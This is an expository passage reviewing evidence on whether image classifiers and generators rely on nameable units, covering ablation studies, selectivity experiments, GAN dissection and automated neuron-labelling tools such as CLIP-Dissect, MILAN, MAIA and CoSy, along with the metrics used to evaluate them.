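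## Does the network rely on the units that people can name?

A unit can respond only to dog heads even if the network recognizes dogs by other means. The unit's outgoing weights might be close to zero, or other units might carry the same information. If many units were like this, naming them accurately would show what the network contains without explaining its answers. Researchers usually test whether a unit matters by ablation, switching it off and measuring what changes. Those who measured overall accuracy concluded that the units with the clearest preferences matter no more than the rest, but others who looked at one class at a time found that some classes depend heavily on single units.

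### Switching a unit off

In most of these experiments, researchers set a unit's activation to zero at every position, leave the rest of the network unchanged and run the test images again. They don't retrain the network, because it might learn to do without the unit. They measure the unit's importance by how much accuracy falls, or how much the loss (the error score that training minimizes) rises.

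Removing units one at a time can underestimate a unit's importance when another unit does the same job. Suppose two units each have an activation of 1 on snowy photographs, and the network outputs "ski resort" when their activations add up to at least 1. Removing either unit alone changes nothing, so both seem useless, but removing both makes the network miss every ski resort. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, warn that this kind of redundancy can lead researchers to dismiss a property that the network needs. They cite Amjad and colleagues (2018), who found that selective units seemed unimportant when removed one at a time but important when removed cumulatively.

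Ablation can also overestimate a unit's importance by putting the network in a state that no photograph would produce. Suppose a unit's activation is always between 8 and 12, and the next layer's biases cancel out the average of 10. Setting the unit to zero may ruin the network's accuracy even if the network makes little use of the differences between 8 and 12.

Setting the unit to its average avoids this problem but can create another. The curve unit 3b:379 is inactive in 89% of cases, so its normal value is zero, and a constant low activation would signal a faint curve everywhere. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tried both methods on networks that classify small photographs and found that averages did more damage than zeros. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, propose using whichever constant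 harms the model least. They report that this is better than earlier methods at identifying the components a model needs to recall facts.

### Selective units that matter no more than others

Morcos and colleagues studied a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. They calculated a selectivity index for each unit in the same way as CCMAS, from its average activation for the class that activates it most and its average for all the others. A unit that averages 4 for its top class and 1 for the rest has an index of (4 − 1)/(4 + 1), or 0.6.

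Morcos and colleagues then removed each unit and compared its selectivity with the resulting rise in the loss. In the digit network, the rank correlation was only 0.095, and many highly selective units had almost no effect. In the CIFAR-10 network, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. They concluded that studying highly selective units, or the images that excite them most, may be misleading.

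Their other experiments suggest that good networks depend less on any single unit. They trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 and removed more and more units from each. The five networks that did best on new images withstood this better than the five that did worst. Networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which they could only memorize, were also more fragile than networks trained on the true labels.

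These results are evidence against reliance on class-selective units, which are not the same as interpretable ones. A curve unit that responds equally to photographs from every class has a class selectivity index of 0, even if its name is accurate. The negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 network came mostly from the early layers, where one would expect it, because a detector for a common edge helps with every class without being selective for any of them. Morcos and colleagues say that they did not measure selectivity for features and don't know whether their results extend to it. Ukita (2018), whom Leavitt and Morcos cite, found that removing units with a strong preference for one orientation harmed classification more than removing units with a weak preference.

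Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) also report, in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, that interpretable units are not critical to how well a network handles new images. But they too use "interpretable" to mean selective for a class.

### Two verdicts on the same unit

Overall accuracy can hide a large effect on one class. Take a network with ten classes that is right 80% of the time on each, and remove either a dog-head unit or an edge unit:

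| | Dogs | Each of the nine other classes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete network | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Without the dog-head unit | 40% | 81% | 76.9% |
| Without the edge unit | 76% | 76% | 76% |

The other classes gain a point when the dog-head unit is removed because the network no longer misclassifies some of their images as dogs. The edge unit is more important when measured by overall accuracy, but the dog-head unit is ten times as important when measured by the damage to the worst-hit class. With 365 classes instead of ten, a 40-point loss in one class would lower overall accuracy by only 0.11 points.

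Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found that removing one unit can barely change a network's overall accuracy but sharply lower its accuracy on particular classes. Unit 115 in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of place responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23% on youth hostels and 15% on bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy by 50% on waterfalls and also reduced it on fountains and hot springs. No single unit's removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1%, but for more than half of the units in that layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10%.

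Zhou and colleagues also reproduced the sceptical result of Morcos and colleagues that removing more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy. However, removing these units did more damage to the worst-affected class. The two studies therefore agree on the measurements but disagree about which one shows that a unit matters. Damage to individual classes is the better measure for judging a unit's name, since a bed detector should matter for bedrooms and not for harbours.

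The largest of 365 accuracy drops will be large partly by chance, because each class has only 200 test images. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer, as in the earlier test of random directions, and removed one random direction at a time. The largest drops were smaller than those for real units, even though each was also the largest of 365. Chance also wouldn't explain why the classes with the largest drops match the images that strongly activate the unit.

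They then tested whether what a unit responds to predicts which class would be harmed most by removing it. For each unit, they scored how well its activation map matched each of 1,198 labelled concepts. They trained a simple classifier on these scores from three networks and tested it on two others. It predicted the correct class 38.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% for random guessing among 365 classes. This supports the inspectors' approach, though a full list of scores contains much more information than a name.

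*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found some units that matter for most classes, some that matter for particular classes and some that don't matter at all. Training also affects how much a network depends on single units. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet with half the units in the last convolutional layer switched off at random at each step, a technique called dropout. This kept the network from relying on any one unit, and removing single units from that layer after training reduced accuracy on individual classes much less. The layer also had far fewer interpretable units, and the network was 2% less accurate.

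### Removing snow from a ski resort

Redundancy is less of a problem when researchers remove several units together. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) did this with VGG-16, another network trained on the 365 kinds of place. They ranked the 512 units of its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one harmed the network's recognition of ski resorts. The top four matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. To avoid overstating the effect, they ranked the units on training images and measured the damage on new ones. The second column shows the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from all other places, with both groups weighted equally, so that guessing scores 50%.

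| Units removed | Ski resorts against the rest | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The results were similar for the other classes. On average, removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 reduced it by 3.6%. Each class therefore depends on a small part of the layer, but classes share some of their units. Even if the network had gone from recognizing every ski resort to recognizing none, overall accuracy would have fallen by only 0.27 points. It fell by 0.7 points, so most of the loss came from other classes.

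Bau and colleagues found that the units that best matched a concept were among the most important for many classes, while units that mattered to one class or none were harder to interpret. This helps explain why class selectivity is a poor guide to which units people can name. Detecting snow helps a network recognise ski resorts, glaciers and igloos, so a good snow detector shouldn't favour just one of those classes.

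The experiment has a weakness as a test of the names, because the researchers chose units by how much damage removing them did and then looked up which concepts they matched. It doesn't show that removing every snow unit would harm the snowy classes and spare the rest. The labels also come from the top 1% of each unit's activations, while ablation removes the weaker ones too. Oikarinen and Weng report in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that a unit's highest activations account for only a very small percentage of its causal effect, and that the images that produce weaker activations are often very different. A unit labelled "snow" could therefore help the network recognize ski resorts partly for reasons unrelated to snow. Removing only the strong activations, and then only the weak ones, would help to show how much each contributes.

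Bau and colleagues also examined adversarial attacks, in which a program changes an image too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the network's answer. One attack made the network classify a ski resort as a bedroom. Activations fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in units for beds, heads and sofas, none of which were in the picture. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those that mattered most to the original class and the false one. The program had no access to the units' names, which makes the match between the names and the classes more convincing. But an attack has to change the units that drive the answer, so it is less surprising that the important units changed than that their names made sense.

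### Networks trained to be less selective

Ablation can show that a trained network uses a unit, but not that a network needs units of that kind. Leavitt and Morcos addressed this second question by changing the training. They added the average selectivity of the units to the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha \times \text{average selectivity}$$

A negative α penalizes selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 copies of each network at each setting. These are the results for a ResNet with 18 layers trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet:

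| α | Average selectivity | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| −3 | 0.12 | no significant difference from ordinary training |

An index of 0.35 means that a unit responds about twice as strongly to its top class as to the others, and 0.12 means about 1.3 times as strongly. The network did slightly better with less selective units, and just as well when their selectivity was a third of the usual level. A ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about two points of accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of 20. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every reward strength tested, down to about 25% at α = 5.

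Under the penalty, a network might move its class-selective responses from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by searching for the weighted combinations with the highest selectivity. Outside the last two convolutional layers, these combinations also became less selective as the penalty grew, so the selectivity had not simply moved into them. In the last two, the best combinations stayed about as selective as before. Detectors for whole objects are most common near the end of a classifier, so the network may still have had class-selective combinations where inspectors would most expect them.

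Leavitt and Morcos conclude, on strong evidence, that class selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. This doesn't conflict with what was found about the bed unit, because a network may depend on a unit even if it could have learned to do without one. The study also measured selectivity for classes, not whether people could name the remaining units. A detector for curves or grass can respond about equally to many classes and so be largely unaffected by the penalty on class selectivity.

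### Drawing trees and doors

Researchers can check a unit's name more directly in a network that produces images. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns a list of random numbers into an image and is trained to make its images look like real photographs. A unit in the generator acts before the image exists, so a "tree unit" helps to draw trees rather than detect them.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, introduced a test with two steps. They first looked for units whose activation maps matched the places where an object appeared in the finished picture. They then forced those units on and off. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey, describes the measure as a comparison of the object's presence in the two resulting images, averaged over all locations and images:

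$$\text{effect} = \text{average}\big[s(x_{\text{on}})\big] - \text{average}\big[s(x_{\text{off}})\big]$$

A program that labels the parts of an image judges whether the object is present. The 2018 study also found units that caused visible flaws, and removing those units improved the pictures.

The 2020 study applied the method to a generator trained on photographs of churches. Bau and colleagues picked the 20 units that best matched trees and switched them off in 10,000 images. The area covered by trees fell by 53.3%, while the buildings stayed the same. Where a tree had stood in front of a church, the generator filled in plausible walls and windows.

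They also set 20 door units to a high activation at one position at a time. This usually added a door of a suitable size and style to a building, most easily where there was already a window, but almost never added one to a tree or the sky. The units therefore contribute to doors, but other units determine whether one appears and what it looks like.

This is better evidence for the names than the ski-resort experiment, because the researchers chose the units for their match with trees or doors before measuring the effect. But it is evidence about groups of 20 units, and nearly half of the tree area remained without them. Similarly, a kitchen generator often drew windows while a unit for windows was inactive, although that unit's activation alone distinguished pictures with large windows from pictures without them 78.2% of the time. Generators and classifiers also do different jobs, so the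 tree and door experiment makes it more plausible that classifiers rely on their named units but doesn't show that they do.

### Three units per class in CLIP

The OpenAI inspectors have published less evidence of this kind. In their most specific ablation, Olah reports that InceptionV1 misclassified right-facing animals without its unit for right-facing heads and necks. The published account is one line on a slide, with no numbers and no result for left-facing animals. Mirroring every test photograph would give a clean comparison, because each pair would show the same animal facing both ways. The hand-written curve detectors test how the network builds a unit, not whether its answers depend on one. Typographic attacks change many of CLIP's units at once, so they can't isolate the effect of a single unit.

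Goh and colleagues tested how well a few units can classify images. They trained a linear classifier to sort ImageNet photographs using the activations of CLIP's units, and limited it to an average of three units per class. The right class was among its top five guesses for 56.4% of the images, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

There were so few weights that the team could read them all. A unit for birds supported classes including bald eagle, magpie and albatross, and a unit for string instruments supported guitars, violins and the banjo. The classes fell into groups that roughly followed ImageNet's hierarchy, even though CLIP had not been trained on ImageNet. Some groups were less conventional, such as one for classes connected with water.

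By modern standards, 56.4% is poor. The unrestricted classifier in the typographic tests had the harder task of putting the right class first, and did so for 74.2% of images, so much of the useful information lies outside the three units. The small classifier shows that a few nameable units contain enough information to recognize many classes. But the team trained that classifier, whereas CLIP's own answers come from comparing an image with a caption, and that comparison may not give the most weight to the same three units.

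### Causal tests in 2025 and 2026

Recent causal tests have mostly changed attention heads or directions instead of units. *Dyslexify* and the 2026 work by Liu, Ye and colleagues changed text heads, and Pach and colleagues changed a "pencil" direction. In each case, the description of the component predicted a particular change in the output.

The recent evidence for single neurons is weaker. The clearest effect comes from the few neurons that cause the outlier patches in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, but someone who inspected the images that activate these neurons most would probably name them incorrectly.

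## Can software do the inspecting, and does it agree with people?

Olah's team spent months on ten curve units, and an inspector who moves to a new network has to start again. Software is much faster. One program labeled the 3,904 units in five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes. Other tools write captions or run their own experiments. Software can replace inspectors only if its labels are at least as accurate as theirs.

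### Matching a unit to a word

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, introduced the four-minute program. It needs a collection of images, which don't have to be labelled, and a list of candidate names, usually the 20,000 most common English words. It works in three steps:

1. CLIP scores how well each word fits each image.
2. The program runs the same images through the network under inspection and records each unit's average activation for each image.
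3. For each unit, it picks the word whose scores best match the activations.

The third step depends heavily on how the program measures a match. Oikarinen and Weng tested several measures on the output units of a ResNet-50, where the right name is the name of the class. With cosine similarity, the program picked the right one of 1,000 class names for only 15.9% of units, probably because this measure gives too much weight to images that don't excite the unit. Their own measure raised the figure to 95%. In simplified form, it is

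$$\text{score}(t) = \log p(t \mid B) - \lambda \log p(t)$$

where B is the set of images that most excite the unit and p(t | B) is the probability, according to CLIP, that word t fits all of them. The second term, p(t), is the average of that probability over all the units in the layer, so it penalizes words that would fit almost any unit. Suppose p(t | B) is 0.04 for "striped" and 0.09 for "animal", while the layer's averages are 0.001 and 0.03. With λ at 1, "striped" wins, because it fits this unit 40 times better than average and "animal" fits only three times better.

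The program can name things that don't appear in its images. Using a collection without any dogs, it gave the right breed for 46 of 118 output units that detect dog breeds. But the full version of the measure uses only the 100 images that excite a unit most, so, like other methods based on top images, it leaves out weaker responses. When Oikarinen and Weng checked a wider range of images, the names fitted the top 0.1% quite well, but many images in the top 1% and 5% were only loosely related to the names.

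Nobody knows the right names for units inside the network, so two evaluators judged whether each name fitted the ten images that activated the unit most strongly. They scored 500 random units, giving 1 for yes, 0.5 for maybe and 0 for no. The average score was 0.655, and the evaluators gave the same answer for 68.4% of units. In a larger study, online workers rated the names 3.57 out of 5 on average, but they also rated randomly chosen words 2.61, so part of the 3.57 reflects a willingness to agree with almost anything.

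### Writing a caption

A single word can't describe a unit that responds to grass near animals but not to grass alone. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN, which describes such units in phrases. MILAN takes the 15 images that most strongly activate a unit and masks everything except the regions where the unit is active. A captioning network then proposes 50 descriptions of what the regions have in common. MILAN ranks them with a score like the one above, which favours specific phrases over those that people use for many units. Hernandez and colleagues trained the captioning network on 60,000 descriptions by online workers, three for each of about 20,000 units.

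On networks left out of its training, MILAN's descriptions scored between 0.31 and 0.38 against the workers' on BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. Network Dissection, which picks the labelled concept that best overlaps a unit's activation maps, scored between 0.21 and 0.25. *DeViL* (2023), a later captioning method trained on the same descriptions, improved only slightly on MILAN, averaging 0.382 against 0.362. These scores aren't percentages, and they are hard to judge without knowing how closely two workers' descriptions of the same unit match. But some of MILAN's errors are obvious. It called brass instruments noodle dishes, and it left cupcakes out of its description of a unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes.

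The workers saw the same 15 masked images as MILAN, so a high score would show only that people and software describe those images similarly. Both can be wrong about the unit. CLIP-Dissect labelled a first-layer unit in another ResNet "underwater", although the unit probably just detects blue. Oikarinen and Weng point out that the human annotators made the same mistake.

### Running experiments

An inspector could test whether a unit detects blue or underwater scenes by showing it a blue wall. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, a system that automates this kind of test. MAIA is built on GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images. The model writes short programs that can retrieve the 15 images that activate a unit most strongly, generate new images from a description, edit existing images and measure the unit's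 activation on any of them. It uses the results to choose its next experiment, until it settles on a description of the unit.

MIT CSAIL's announcement *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes a MAIA run in which the candidate explanations for a unit's activation were facial expressions, chins and neckties. Adding a bow tie to a picture of a face increased the activation, which favours neckties. MAIA can also prompt a fresh copy of GPT-4V to describe the images without information about the earlier experiments, which serves the same purpose as blind labelling.

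Rott Shaham and colleagues ran MAIA on 100 units from each of three networks, and human experts described a quarter of these units using the same tools. GPT-4 then used the descriptions to write prompts for images that should excite each unit and images that shouldn't. MAIA's descriptions predicted the units' activations better than MILAN's in all three networks, and often about as well as the experts'.

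The researchers also built 85 artificial units with known answers. Each was a program that detected one thing, either of two things, or one thing only when it appeared with another, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges saw the right answer and chose the closer of two descriptions. They preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's 73% of the time and the experts' to MILAN's 83% of the time. They preferred MAIA's to the experts' 53% of the time, which is close to a tie because the experts had described only about 21 units. The artificial units are easier to describe than many real ones, because each detects something with a simple name.

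Better evidence for MAIA comes from a practical task. A classifier had learned four dog breeds from pictures in which each breed usually appeared against the same kind of background. MAIA examined 50 of its most informative units and picked 22 that seemed to respond to a breed regardless of background. The researchers trained a new classifier on those 22 units alone and tested it on pictures that paired the breeds with different backgrounds. It was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 73.1% for the original classifier and 75.7% for one using 22 units chosen by a purely statistical method. MAIA's experiments had therefore found a difference between the units that the statistical method missed.

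Rott Shaham and colleagues say MAIA still needs supervision, because it is prone to confirmation bias and draws conclusions from small samples. The image tools also fail sometimes. They follow an instruction to replace a bow tie with a plain shirt better than an instruction to remove the bow tie.

### Tools from 2025 and 2026

Several newer tools also test their labels. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) uses a newer language model and a modified version of MAIA's tools to look for the visual attributes a classifier relies on. In *LINE* (2026), a language model repeatedly proposes labels for a unit and tests them on generated images. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) criticizes earlier methods, including MAIA, for concentrating on images that strongly excite a unit even though the unit may have no well-defined function.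 Its method builds images from a proposed concept and checks whether the unit responds as the label predicts.

*AnyBottle* (2026) uses a compact version of MAIA to label learned directions. The instructions recommend one to three prompts or edits per experiment, and MAIA is asked for a conclusion after 25 rounds. Small experiments save computing time but make it easier to settle on a label too early.

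*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) applies the same approach to neurons in a monkey's visual cortex. The software tests its explanations on digital twins, models that predict a neuron's response to an image. The study also warns that a neuron may seem uninterpretable only because researchers have tried too few kinds of image.

### Cats or whiskers?

Many units in the mixed3b layer looked to Olah's team like detectors for curves, boundaries or eyes, but the Network Dissection software had matched them weakly with something else, often an object that a layer so close to the pixels seems unlikely to detect. For example, its best match for unit 372 was cats, but the team saw a detector for whiskers pointing left.

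The evidence on curves favors the inspectors, because drawings of curves, which contain no objects, strongly excite the ten units that the team studied in detail. For unit 372, "whiskers" is more plausible than "cat" because a whisker is a much simpler pattern, but the team doesn't describe a test that would rule out cats. If left-pointing whiskers aren't among the concepts in its dataset, Network Dissection can only assign a concept that tends to accompany them. CLIP-Dissect used a much longer list of concepts but made a similar error when it gave the label "zebra" to a unit that probably detects stripes.

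The inspectors' name could also be too narrow, because the unit might respond to any fine lines that fan out to the left. A few edited photographs would separate the three explanations:

| Image | Cat detector | Left-whisker detector | Detector for lines fanning left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One side of a cat's face, whiskers pointing left | strong | strong | strong |
| The same photograph mirrored | strong | weak | weak |
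| The same photograph with the whiskers painted out | strong | weak | weak |
| A seal with whiskers pointing left | weak | strong | strong |
| A brush with bristles fanning left | weak | weak | strong |

The mirrored photograph is the easiest test because it needs no careful editing. If the unit's activation drops sharply, "cat" is wrong.

### Generating images from the label

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) introduced an automatic way to score a unit's label. An image generator draws pictures of what the label describes, and a program compares the unit's activations on these with its activations on ordinary photographs. One score, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen generated image activates the unit more than a randomly chosen photograph does. Another, the mean activation difference (MAD), is the gap between the two average activations, measured in standard deviations.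 For output units in four networks, the true class names averaged an AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random class names averaged between 0.44 and 0.49.

Kopf and colleagues then scored labels for 50 random units near the end of each of six networks. CLIP-Dissect averaged between 0.78 and 0.95. INVERT averaged between 0.73 and 0.96, but it has an advantage because it chooses labels by their AUC, which measures how well a unit separates a label's images from others. MILAN's averages of 0.44 to 0.65 were close to chance. Some of its labels, such as "white areas" and "nothing", are hard to draw, so the image generator's limits may partly explain the low scores. In a ResNet-18, all the labelling methods did worse in the earlier layers, which is consistent with the problems in mixed3b.

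This method couldn't settle the dispute over unit 372. If the generator draws cats with whiskers, "cat" will get a high score even if the unit responds only to the whiskers.

### Labels that are half right

A score that is low for random labels may still be high for a label that is too broad or too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with six pictures: two of dogs and one each of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit for pets is active for the dogs and the cat.

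| Label | Active images that fit the label | Images fitting the label that are active | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

The first measure doesn't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and the second doesn't distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat". Only the intersection over union, which counts both kinds of error, identifies the right label.

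Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests for scoring methods. They began with a concept that describes a unit well and a list of the images that show it. For the missing-labels test, they deleted a random half of the list. For the extra-labels test, they doubled it by adding random images. A reliable score should fall in both cases. They tried 18 measures on units from vision and language models and recorded how often each one fell:

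| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the strongest images that fit | 98.7% | 0% |
| AUC, as used in *CoSy* | 52.8% | 99.99% |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Correlation on half top, half random images | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation on all images | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% |

Five measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve. Most of the others failed because they don't work for rare concepts. Suppose a unit is active for exactly the 100 butterflies in a collection of 100,000 images. If someone wrongly labels another 100 images as butterflies, the label's accuracy falls only from 100% to 99.9%, but the intersection over union falls from 1 to 0.5.

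AUC and MAD fail the missing-labels test, so a high *CoSy* score doesn't rule out a label that is too narrow. Pictures of black cats activate a cat detector about as much as pictures of cats in general, so "black cat" would score about as well as "cat". Oikarinen and colleagues consider the measure used to evaluate MAIA on real units to be close to MAD, so those results may have the same weakness.

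### What this means for labels given by hand

When people name a unit from its top images, they are in effect measuring what share of those images fit the name. Zhou and colleagues' paid workers applied this measure to objects in 2014, and the evaluators of CLIP-Dissect used it too. This share never fell when Oikarinen and colleagues added extra labels, so nothing in the procedure stops an inspector from choosing a name that is too broad. If all the top images for unit 372 show cats with whiskers pointing left, "animal", "cat" and "left-pointing whiskers" all score 100%.

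These results don't show that most hand-given names are wrong. The curve units also passed tests with drawn stimuli, and blind labelling covered the whole activation range of 3b:379. But taking the same number of images from each activation bin oversamples strong activations, much like the mixture of top and random images that made correlation fail. The plots therefore need the weighting described earlier before anyone can use them to judge how well a name fits.

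To use any of the five reliable measures, an inspector must know which images in a large, representative collection show the concept. Software could provide those labels, but its mistakes would matter most for rare concepts. If 100 of 100,000 images show left-pointing whiskers, and a program flags all of them and 1% of the rest, more than 90% of the flagged images will not show left-pointing whiskers.
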